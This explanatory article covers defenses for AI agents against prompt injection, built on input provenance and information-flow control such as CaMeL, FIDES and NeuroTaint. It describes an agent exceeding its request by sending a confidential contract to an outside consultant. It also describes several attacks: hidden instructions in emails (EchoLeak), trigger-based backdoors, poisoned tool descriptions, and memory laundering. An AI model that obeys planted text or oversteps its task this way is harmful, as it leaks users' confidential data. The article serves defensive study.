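# What tracing an AI agent's inputs can protect against, and what depends on trusting the model

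## How a harmful agent action can start in the inputs or in the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the model's output can send mail, run commands or change files. An agent can cause damage that a chatbot cannot, because its output often takes effect before anyone has read it. The damage can start in the agent's inputs or in the model. Someone may plant instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, or the model may already behave harmfully because an attacker tampered with it or its developer trained it badly.

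Since 2025, researchers have built defenses against planted instructions. These defenses record where each piece of text came from and stop untrusted text from steering consequential actions. The record, called input provenance, covers what went into the model on a given occasion, but not how the model was made.

### The parts of an agent

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, define agents as hybrid systems: ordinary software combined with one or more AI models. The model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Write x for the tokens so far and w for the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The model then computes

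P(next token | x, w)

The surrounding program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to x and runs the model again. A long plan or a letter comes about in exactly the same way as a single word. Apart from the random draw, x and w are all that goes into the computation, so a harmful output has to come from the input, from the weights, or from the two together. (The surrounding program can have bugs of its own, but those are a matter for ordinary software security.)

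Some of the output consists of tool calls, which are text in a fixed format that names a tool and its settings. A call to a mail tool might give a recipient, a subject, a body and an attachment. Program code recognises the call, executes it and appends the result to x, where it affects everything the model produces next. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which bring information in, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. Many agents have both, along with a memory that carries text over from earlier sessions. In conventional software, a programmer fixes most of the steps beforehand, whereas an agent's next step depends on what it has just read. This makes the agent useful but also allows a stranger's text to redirect it.

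### Why a model has no built-in way to tell an order from data

Several parties contribute to x. The operator, the company that runs the agent, writes a system message with standing directions. The user types requests. Mail, files and web pages arrive as tool results. Text from the operator and the user is trusted input because they are allowed to direct the agent. Text from anyone else is untrusted input, even an invoice from an honest supplier, because the supplier has no authority over the agent.

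Software keeps these contributions separate only until the model runs. *Chat templates*, a developer guide from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, explains that the program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template then turns the list into one sequence of tokens, adding control tokens to mark where each role begins or ends. These markers are a convention that the model learns in training. Two chat models in the guide use entirely different markers, even though they were trained from the same base model. If the program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. An older version of the guide, *Templates for Chat Models*, says that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles".

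A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE*, a conventional model uses the same embedding for a token whether it appears in an instruction or in a document to be processed, so the model has to infer the difference from context. Their experimental design applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that instructions and data look different from the first layer on. In small models (7 to 13 billion weights) with no training against attacks, the rotation cut the average success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one.

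Commercial developers have mostly trained their models to rank the roles instead. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) states the rule that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction only when it does not conflict with a higher-priority one. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool results, according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026). This training has an effect, and most products depend on it, but it produces a learned tendency that transfers unevenly. *Position, Role or Label?* summarises a benchmark of 37 model variants across 2,336 scenarios, which found that a model's obedience to the system message over the user did not predict how well it resisted conflicting text in tool outputs. That resistance is what matters for an agent that reads mail, because the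 messages reach it as tool outputs.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation. The study wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five different roles and trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect which role the model's internal activity represented. When a text's markers and style disagreed, the internal activity matched the style. Text written to sound like the user, or like the model's own reasoning, was represented that way even inside a tool result. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, work with such probes found that attacks using this kind of forged reasoning succeed 60% of the time against frontier models.

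Older technologies had the same weakness and fixed it. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how the phone system prevented this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries solved it by passing the form's contents to the database as data, which it can never interpret as commands.

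Language models probably can't have an equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads engineers. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce a boundary between them. A model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that holds privileges and that an outsider can manipulate into using them. It concludes that a complete fix may never come and that designers should limit what a confused model can do. Architectures like ASIDE may eventually weaken the premise that models lack this boundary, but their results so far don't amount to a guarantee.

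### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if they came from the user. The term dates from 2022, when people at first pictured the attacker as a user typing something to make a chatbot ignore its operator's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe the version that matters most for agents, which it named indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text where the victim's system is likely to retrieve it, on a web page or in an email, without ever accessing the system directly.

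They showed that the attack worked on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time. When the chatbot read a web page from the browser's sidebar, text hidden from the user could steer it. They also built test applications on GPT-4. They foresaw assistants that read and send email and look up personal data, and injections that spread from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. An injection could be very short if it only directed the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

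In June 2025 the security startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to open or click anything. The attacker's instructions made Copilot look up private data and put it into a web address pointing to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traced the flaw to a combination found in many products: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and some way to send data out.

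Eighteen months later, the product still had this combination. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains in it on December 3, 2026. Each began with hidden instructions in an email that the victim had not opened (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers know of no affected customers, but criminals have adopted the general idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

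### Backdoors and other faults in the weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a type of task. What the model does when triggered is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data or by altering the weights after training. A model is compromised if an attacker has altered its training data, weights or accompanying files, whether or not this created a backdoor.

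Greshake and colleagues noted that backdoors and indirect injection are similar, since both let an outsider take over what the model does. But they stressed that an injection takes little technical skill and almost no control over the model, while a backdoor requires access to the model's development or distribution. That probably explains why most publicly recorded attacks on agents are injections. It is a weak reason to ignore backdoors, because an attacker needs to get in only once to affect every user of the model.

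Even if no attacker has tampered with a model's weights, its training can leave it unreliable and cause it to take harmful actions. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It indiscriminately collected the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. Attackers can also exploit a model's own errors. Models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often.

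### Threat models and trusted components

A security claim means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can read or change. For example, "This agent is safe from prompt injection" could mean that it is safe from strangers who can send it email, or it could make the far stronger claim that it is safe even from strangers who can also edit its memory.

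A trusted component is one that the security claim relies on and that the attacker can't reach under the threat model. It may well be untrustworthy, and if it is, the claim fails. Trusted input, by contrast, is input from a source that is allowed to give the agent orders. An agent that receives only trusted input can still run on an untrustworthy model.

In their survey, Kim and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have at the time of the attack. External adversaries can only alter things the agent may retrieve, user-level adversaries can write into its prompt, and internal adversaries can reach its components. They classify model backdoors under internal adversaries, a position they call the most severe and the least practical. This sorting fits backdoors poorly, because whoever planted one may have had access a year ago and have none today.

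### The office assistant and four ways to lose a contract

The example from here on is an office assistant that reads its user's mail and files, reads the web, and can send mail. It therefore has everything the EchoLeak attack required. The user asks it to summarise Monday's supplier mail and send the summary to Dana, a colleague. The operator's system message includes today's date, which the assistant needs to work out which day "Monday" was. The correct result is one message to Dana containing the summary. The user's files include a confidential contract, and an attacker wants the assistant to send it to an outside address.

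In case A, one of the supplier messages contains hidden instructions, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to find the contract and mail it to an address given in the message. Nobody has altered the model's weights, and it handles ordinary mail as its developer intended, but it follows the hidden instructions as though the user had written them. A more resistant model might have ignored them, so the weights play some part, but the message specifies the whole harmful action, including which file to send and where to send it.

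In case B, the mail is clean, but months ago someone planted a backdoor in the model's weights, with a date as its trigger. The backdoor makes the assistant look for contracts and send them to an address encoded in the weights. Until that date, the assistant summarises mail normally. On that date, the trigger reaches the model through the operator's own system message, and the assistant sends the contract to the encoded address as well as giving Dana the summary.

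Case C requires both a trigger in the inputs and a backdoor in the model. The supplier's email includes a phrase that reads like ordinary business prose and contains no instructions. A sound model would only summarise the email, but this model has a backdoor that reacts to the phrase, with the same payload as in case B. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email to trigger it, although the attack also depends on much deeper access at some earlier time.

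Case D has no attacker. The emails are legitimate and nobody has tampered with the model. One supplier mentions the contract in passing, and the assistant goes beyond its request by attaching the contract to Dana's message and copying in an outside consultant from the user's address book. This sends the contract outside the company, though nobody planned it.

Which of these four cases can a record of where the assistant's inputs came from catch?

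## How input provenance is recorded and enforced

Researchers built input provenance defenses for case A, in which a supplier's message carries hidden instructions to send the contract away. A program has to attach a source to every value, keep that source attached as the agent copies and summarises, and check it against a rule before each action, because a record of sources can't block an action by itself. Computer scientists worked out the mathematics for this fifty years ago to protect military files.

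### Labels and the rule for combining them

Ordinary access control decides who may open a file but does little to control what they do with its contents, so someone with clearance can copy a paragraph from a secret file into a public one. Information-flow control tracks the information itself by attaching a label to every value, and anything computed from a value inherits its label. The theory dates from Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which worked out the rules such labels have to obey.

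Denning gives each file or variable a security class. Write A → B if information of class A may flow into a place of class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from a value a of class A and a value b of class B. The combining rule is then

class of f(a, b) = A ⊕ B

for any function f, whether it adds two numbers or merges two documents. The operator ⊕ has to be the least upper bound of the two classes, also known as their join. This means that A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, and that if A and B may both flow into some class C, then A ⊕ B may flow there too. The first condition closes a loophole: a program that could store a + b in a place where it could not store a would only need to set b to zero. The second keeps the combined label from being stricter than necessary.

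Labels for agents usually have two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read a value, and the integrity part records whether an untrusted party could have influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining two values joins their labels. If either value is untrusted, the result is untrusted, so T ⊕ U = U. The join of two sets of readers is their intersection, because only someone who may read both values may read the result.

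Suppose that the supplier's message in case A has the label (U, {user, Dana, supplier}) and the confidential contract has the label (T, {user, Dana}). A text that draws on both gets

(U, {user, Dana, supplier}) ⊕ (T, {user, Dana}) = (U, {user, Dana})

The text is untrusted because the supplier contributed to it, and the supplier is not allowed to read it because it contains parts of the contract. A policy that follows these labels can let the assistant mail the text to Dana, but would not let it send the text to an outside address or use anything in the text to decide where other mail goes.

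Information can also flow without being copied. Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who then looks at b learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow and a direct copy an explicit flow. Agents often produce implicit flows. If an assistant emails Dana only when a supplier complains, the existence of the email reveals that the supplier complained. Noninterference, the property that changing the untrusted input cannot change a protected action, requires controlling both kinds of flow.

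Combining labels can only make them more restrictive, so a practical system needs a way to remove one deliberately. Declassification lifts a restriction on who may read a value, and endorsement marks an untrusted value as trusted. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The details are untrusted but determine where the money goes, so they have to be endorsed, either by a rule written in advance or by the user confirming the payment. Every endorsement is an intentional gap in the protection, so Garby and colleagues want it to appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find it.

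### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A language model's output can depend on any token in its input, so the safe label for the output is the join of the labels on everything the model has read. Once an ordinary agent has opened an email from a supplier, everything it does for the rest of the session counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o solved 93.3% of the Slack tasks without a policy, but only 20.0% when a policy blocked consequential actions in an untrusted context.

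The usual remedy is to split the work between two models. Willison proposed such a split in 2023 under the name Dual LLM, as he recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planner that can direct tools receives only trusted input, while a reader with no tools handles the untrusted text. The planner refers to the reader's results by name, for example "$email-summary-1", without receiving their contents.

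Willison's original design had a flaw. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to extract the address, and instructions hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then passes this address to the mail tool without seeing it. The assistant follows the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

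### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", fixes this flaw by adding labels to the split. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before any tool has run. For the office assistant, the program might look like this (the tool names are invented):

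```
dana    = find_contact("Dana")
mail    = get_emails(group="suppliers", date="2026-11-30")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", mail, type=Text)
send_email(to=dana, subject="Monday's supplier mail", body=summary)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which models already write well. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the planner cannot define its own functions or use recursion. These limits make it easier to follow data through the program.

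The program calls the reader like any other function. It passes a question, some data and the type of answer it expects, such as an email address, a number or free text. The answer goes into a variable and never back to the planner.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of the labels. Each value carries a list of its sources and a list of the people allowed to read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). One tool result can contain several labels. For example, the description in a calendar entry may count as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, while the list of people allowed to read it depends on who was invited. Whatever the reader extracts from a text inherits that text's labels.

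Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, its settings and their labels to a policy, a short Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for changing a password, for instance, allows the call only if the new password comes from a trusted source. For outgoing mail, Willison describes a rule that lets the system send freely to trusted recipients but requires it to ask the user about unknown ones. The interpreter acts as a reference monitor. It does not interpret natural language, so it cannot follow hidden instructions to make an exception.

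*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee for a single agent. Its core is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add new ones. The policy also applies to the data in every tool call. Whenever a plan has branches, the guarantee is weaker than noninterference, because a stranger's text can still influence whether a planned action happens. This limitation doesn't affect the four-line program above, which has no branches.

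### Case A, line by line

The planner writes all four lines before the assistant fetches any messages. The first line looks up Dana in the user's address book, which the operator has declared a trusted source. The second line fetches Monday's supplier mail, including the message with the hidden instructions. The interpreter stores the text in the variable "mail" and labels it untrusted. In an ordinary assistant, the hidden instructions would now enter the context of the model that chooses the next step, but in CaMeL the planner has already chosen all the steps.

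The third line gives the mail to the reader, which may be completely misled by the instructions in it. But the reader has no tool for opening files or sending mail. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores in "summary" with an untrusted label. The fourth line sends this text to Dana. The policy allows the call because the recipient comes from a trusted source and Dana may read the supplier's mail. Nothing in the program opens the contract or uses the outside address, so the attack can affect only the summary.

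The attacker can still partly control what Dana reads. Willison (2025) discusses a similar task in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, in which an agent emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Untrusted text in the calendar might corrupt the body of that email, but it can't change the recipient. In case A, Dana could receive a false summary, a link to a fake login page, or new instructions aimed at Dana's own assistant.

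Separating the planner from the reader was enough to protect the contract here. Labels become essential when the user's task already includes the steps an attacker needs. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the contract to the address given in the supplier's message. The plan would open the contract and mail it to whatever address the reader extracts, so an injection would only have to change the address. CaMeL's labels show that the address came from untrusted mail, so the policy can block the call or require the user's approval. The call can also be blocked because the contract's list of permitted readers includes no outside address.

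Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the attacker could use the plan without changing it. Separation alone should therefore stop about two-thirds of these attacks, while stopping the rest depends on labels and policies.

The same labels can obstruct legitimate work. In the example, Dana was a permitted reader of the supplier's mail from the start. Costa and colleagues suggest a more natural rule, under which the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients. Under that rule, Dana isn't permitted to read the supplier's message, so the assistant can't send the summary until someone approves it, even though the user explicitly asked the assistant to send it.

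### How FIDES differs

Like CaMeL, FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, separates a planner from a reader and checks labels before tool calls. The main difference is that CaMeL's planner produces the whole plan at the start, whereas FIDES calls its planner repeatedly and gets one action per turn, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

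FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context, which is everything the planner has seen so far. After each tool call, it compares this label with the label of every field in the result. Fields that would leave the context's label unchanged go straight to the planner. FIDES hides the others in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. For example, the planner might see when a message arrived but not what it contains. The planner can pass the hidden text to another tool or ask the reader a question about it. It can also open the variable, but this adds the text to its context and makes the context untrusted.

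In case A, FIDES's planner can have the reader summarise the hidden messages and then send the result to Dana. The attack then stops at the same point as in CaMeL. If the planner opens the malicious message instead, it may well follow the instructions and request a call that mails the contract away. The policy refuses that call because it comes from an untrusted context. FIDES can thus tolerate a planner that has fallen for an injection, while CaMeL prevents the planner from reading the injection at all. But once FIDES's planner has opened the message, the policy would also refuse the legitimate mail to Dana.

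FIDES can also account for how much information a value can carry. Costa and colleagues describe a user who wants the agent to check recent emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The planner needs information from untrusted mail to decide whether to continue, so it gets a yes-or-no answer from the reader and opens only that answer. A policy may allow this because a single bit is unlikely to convey an instruction. This is in effect an endorsement with a known maximum size, though an attacker could still flip the bit and cause an unwanted entry. The published AgentDojo tests did not use this feature.

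Costa and colleagues proved that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of confidential data to public places. Explicit secrecy does not cover implicit flows, so someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still learn something about the data. They considered noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and gave a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference, apart from deliberate endorsements.

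### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks across four environments. To test security, evaluators combine each task with several attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran their tests with GPT-4o and measured the following task completion rates without attacks.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no defense | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
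|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Against the undefended agent, 152 injections succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded against any of the designs once Costa and colleagues had inspected the apparent successes and removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Averaged over the four environments, security reduced the share of tasks FIDES completed from about 84% to 50%. A better planning model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

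The figures usually quoted for CaMeL come from its developers, who reported 67% of tasks solved in the first version of their paper and 77% in a later one, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other groups have measured much lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reports that when CaMeL's released code was run through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues got 49 of 97 with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

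Garby and colleagues reran only the banking tasks, using two models, with the policy checks off and then on. CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the checks were off, and 37.5% with both when they were on. Differences in the planning model and in how refused calls are treated probably explain much of the spread between the published figures. The low scores may also understate CaMeL's practical usefulness, because a refused call usually means a failed task on the benchmark, while a real user could often approve the call.

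CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as an agent with no defense.

The perfect security scores are weaker evidence than they look. Garby and colleagues calculate that resisting every attack across 47 combinations is statistically compatible with a true resistance rate of only 92.4%. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also fitted the labels to the attacks being tested, and a company deploying an agent has no list of the attacks it will face. The argument from the designs' structure is a better reason to trust them because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, but it depends on its assumptions being true.

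### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's messages, the operator's system message, the tool descriptions and the language models themselves can be trusted, and that the attacker can only tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's threat model also treats the user's and operator's prompts and the output of some tools as trusted.

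The labels must be correct. An address book can reasonably be trusted if only the user edits it, but some mail programs save the address of everyone who writes in, so a stranger could add an entry. Labels for who may read a message are also partly guesswork, because Costa and colleagues infer them from the email's addresses, and people may have shared the message more widely. The stored record also needs protection if anyone is to rely on it later. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal tampering.

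Every consequential action must pass through the check. In its standard form, FIDES checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. But in the EchoLeak attack, the assistant wrote a web address that carried private data out. If a product loads such addresses automatically, displaying a reply can send data out, so it needs a check too. Costa and colleagues note that designers can move the check to cover replies as well.

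Someone has to write and maintain the policy, and it must forbid the right things. CaMeL's developers list this among its limitations, together with the risk that users who are constantly asked for approval will start agreeing to everything. Willison, after two decades in application security, is wary of any design that makes end users think about security policies.

Finally, the user's request must be trustworthy, because the planner treats all of it as instructions. If the user pastes a paragraph from a stranger's website into the request, that paragraph becomes trusted input. Each of these assumptions can fail even when the models are sound.

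Different parts of the system support different properties:

| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text cannot add a tool call to a CaMeL plan | An honest request, and an interpreter that keeps tool results from the planner |
| Untrusted data cannot determine a protected setting, such as a recipient | Source labels, the interpreter and the policy |
| Confidential data goes only to permitted readers | Reader labels, the interpreter, the policy, and tools that do what their descriptions promise |
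| The plan does what the user asked | The planner |
| Summaries and extracted values are accurate | The reader and the original text |

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks the last two properties in general. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. A policy may happen to block the resulting action, but it cannot compare a plan with what the user meant.

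The planner also supplies some values itself. In the four-line program, "Monday's supplier mail" is a literal, a value written directly into the code, and it needs a label like any other. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, gives literals its highest level of trust. FIDES gives them the label of the planner's context, which is trusted until the planner opens something untrusted. CaMeL's password policy implies that CaMeL trusts literals too. The policy rejects a password that "does not come from the user", so a user can set a particular password only if the copy the planner writes into the program counts as trusted.

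Denning likewise suggested that constants could belong to the least restricted class. That is reasonable when an honest programmer writes the program, but in an agent, a planner model writes it. If the planner writes an email address into the program, the address gets a trusted label whether the planner copied it from the user's request or produced it from its own weights. This matters if there is reason to suspect the planner.

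## Where provenance tracking fails although the model is sound

An attacker may still get the contract out even if the planner, the reader and every other model in the office assistant work as their developers intended. The guarantee also depends on labels, which can be wrong or go missing. Overcautious labels stop the attack, but they also stop much of the user's work.

### Attacker text from a trusted source

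Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Many agents now get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, which the planner reads before planning. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on real MCP servers, covers tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a description. The agent accepts the whole description as a factual account of what the tool does.

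Suppose a calendar tool's description mentions that outgoing summaries must also go to an "archive" address. CaMeL's planner could write that address into its program, where it would count as trusted like any other literal. A policy that checked only where the recipient came from would then let the summary go to the attacker. (The contract would be safer, because its list of permitted readers doesn't include the address.)

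The best fix for this case is to discard the supplied description and generate a new one from the tool's code. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) tested this on seven published attacks, and none of the malicious instructions or misleading terms remained in the new descriptions. The method needs access to the code, which the owner of a remote server may not provide. It also doesn't change the code, so a harmful tool with an accurate description still has to be caught by other means, such as malware scanning.

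A tool can also cause private data to be labelled public by returning it in a later call. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) showed this on CaMeL with a tool that the deployer had declared free of side effects. The tool received a private email in its first call and returned the text in its second. CaMeL labelled that reply public and let the agent mail it to an untrusted recipient, even in strict mode, although it refused to send the private email directly. The leak depended on that one wrong declaration, because CaMeL's default policy would otherwise have refused the first call.

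Trust labels on shared files become inaccurate more gradually. An operator might mark the company's shared drive as trusted because only employees can open it, and a year later someone gives a supplier permission to edit one spreadsheet. The supplier can then write input that the system treats as trusted. If the assistant looks up Dana's address in that spreadsheet, the supplier can choose where the summary goes. Software packages have the same problem. Verifying a download from a public registry shows that the file came from the registry, but anyone could have written the instructions in its documentation.

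In all these cases the label records which channel the text came through, when it should record who wrote it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a stricter rule: a tool's output is trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into the call was trusted. This stops an approved tool from turning attacker text into trusted text by repeating it. A similar rule for confidentiality would still miss the leak in CaMeL, because the private email went in on one call and came out on another.

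Rules of this kind don't help if a source on the approved list is compromised. To address this, Louck proposes requiring two independent trusted sources to confirm a value from an untrusted source before the agent acts on it. For a supplier's new bank account, the two sources might be the company's own register and a confirmation from the bank.

### Influence without copying

Labels that follow copied text can miss text that only influences a decision. Suppose the user tells the assistant to send the signed contract to the supplier's lawyer once the supplier confirms the agreed price. The user has named the file and the recipient, so the supplier's email only determines whether the assistant sends the contract. A false confirmation would make the assistant send it, but none of the email's words would appear in the tool call.

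*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines untrusted text as influencing a tool call if the agent would not have made the call, or would have made it with different settings, had the text been replaced with something neutral and everything else stayed the same. NeuroTaint, an auditor they built in April 2026, looks for such influence in the agent's log after a run, so it can find a harmful flow but can't prevent one.

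NeuroTaint reconstructs which untrusted sources could have reached each consequential call, including through memory. It then searches the call for a unique marker that it attached to the source text, wording that overlaps with the source, or a passage with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it shows a judge model the agent's history with the untrusted text replaced by a placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

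To test this, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text reaches or changes a consequential call. In the other half it does neither, although many of these scenarios contain both an untrusted source and a consequential call. The comparison was with FIDES, run on the same source and tool labels:

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
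|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed a decision without being copied | 40 | 37 found | 17 found |
| Text crossed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 found | 5 found |
| Source and call present, no influence | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Similar topic, no influence | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

Over all 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. FIDES found 54.0% of the real flows, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES.

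This is good evidence that NeuroTaint can recover flows that leave no visible trace, but weak evidence against FIDES. A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a poor fit between the system and the test than a failure to track labels. FIDES is designed to block calls from an untrusted context, whether or not any words were copied. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which test whether a system can recognize an unsafe action rather than identify its cause.

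The 94 false alarms show that a path from a source to a call is weak evidence that the source affected the call. An investigator needs to know whether it did, but a defense that only has to block the call may not.

For blocking, program code can handle the decision itself, using the idea behind Denning's implicit flows. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep running across several requests, checks a plan step by step and keeps a label for the circumstances under which each step runs. In the notation used for combining labels,

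label of a step = label of its data ⊕ label of the conditions it runs under

Every step in a loop over supplier messages inherits the messages' label. By the same rule, the sending step in the contract example is untrusted because it runs only if the supplier says yes by email, and the policy can then require asking the user. This works only if the condition appears in the program. When a model reads the email and decides internally, the tracking code has no branch to inspect and must treat everything the model does next as untrusted.

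### Labels lost in memory

A model usually summarizes text before it goes into an agent's memory. The summary may keep an attacker's request but omit that it came from a stranger. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to "resume workflow PM-A011" when setting up a monitor. The memory-writing model stores this as the user's own workflow, and in a later session the agent treats it as something the user wanted.

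When Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, wrote the memories, the later attack succeeded in 93% of synthetic cases and 49% of cases adapted from AgentDojo. Content filtering didn't help much, because the rewriting had removed the suspicious wording. In scenarios built from recorded agent runs, a content filter let 52% of attacks through.

The repair stores the source in a separate field that the memory-writing model can't change. Each claim in a memory then gets no more authority than its least trusted source. Before a tool call, ordinary code finds the memories that support the call's settings and compares their authority with the risk of the action. A memory derived from a web page can still inform an answer, but it can't authorise a purchase by itself. In the tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through, provided the platform had recorded the sources and risk levels correctly.

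Louck tested a similar repair on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5's chat version. An attacker's note saved in one session steered a consequential action in 68% of runs when the agent had rewritten it, a trusted tool had repeated it, or several planted notes appeared to confirm it. When the system recorded each note's source as it was saved and didn't let that record change, no attack succeeded. Untrusted memories could still bias the agent's answers, which this defense doesn't try to prevent.

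### Agent worms

Lost labels become more dangerous when agents write to each other. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studied three open-source agent frameworks, which it left unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. Agents in these frameworks keep files, such as a list of pending tasks, that the software reloads on a schedule.

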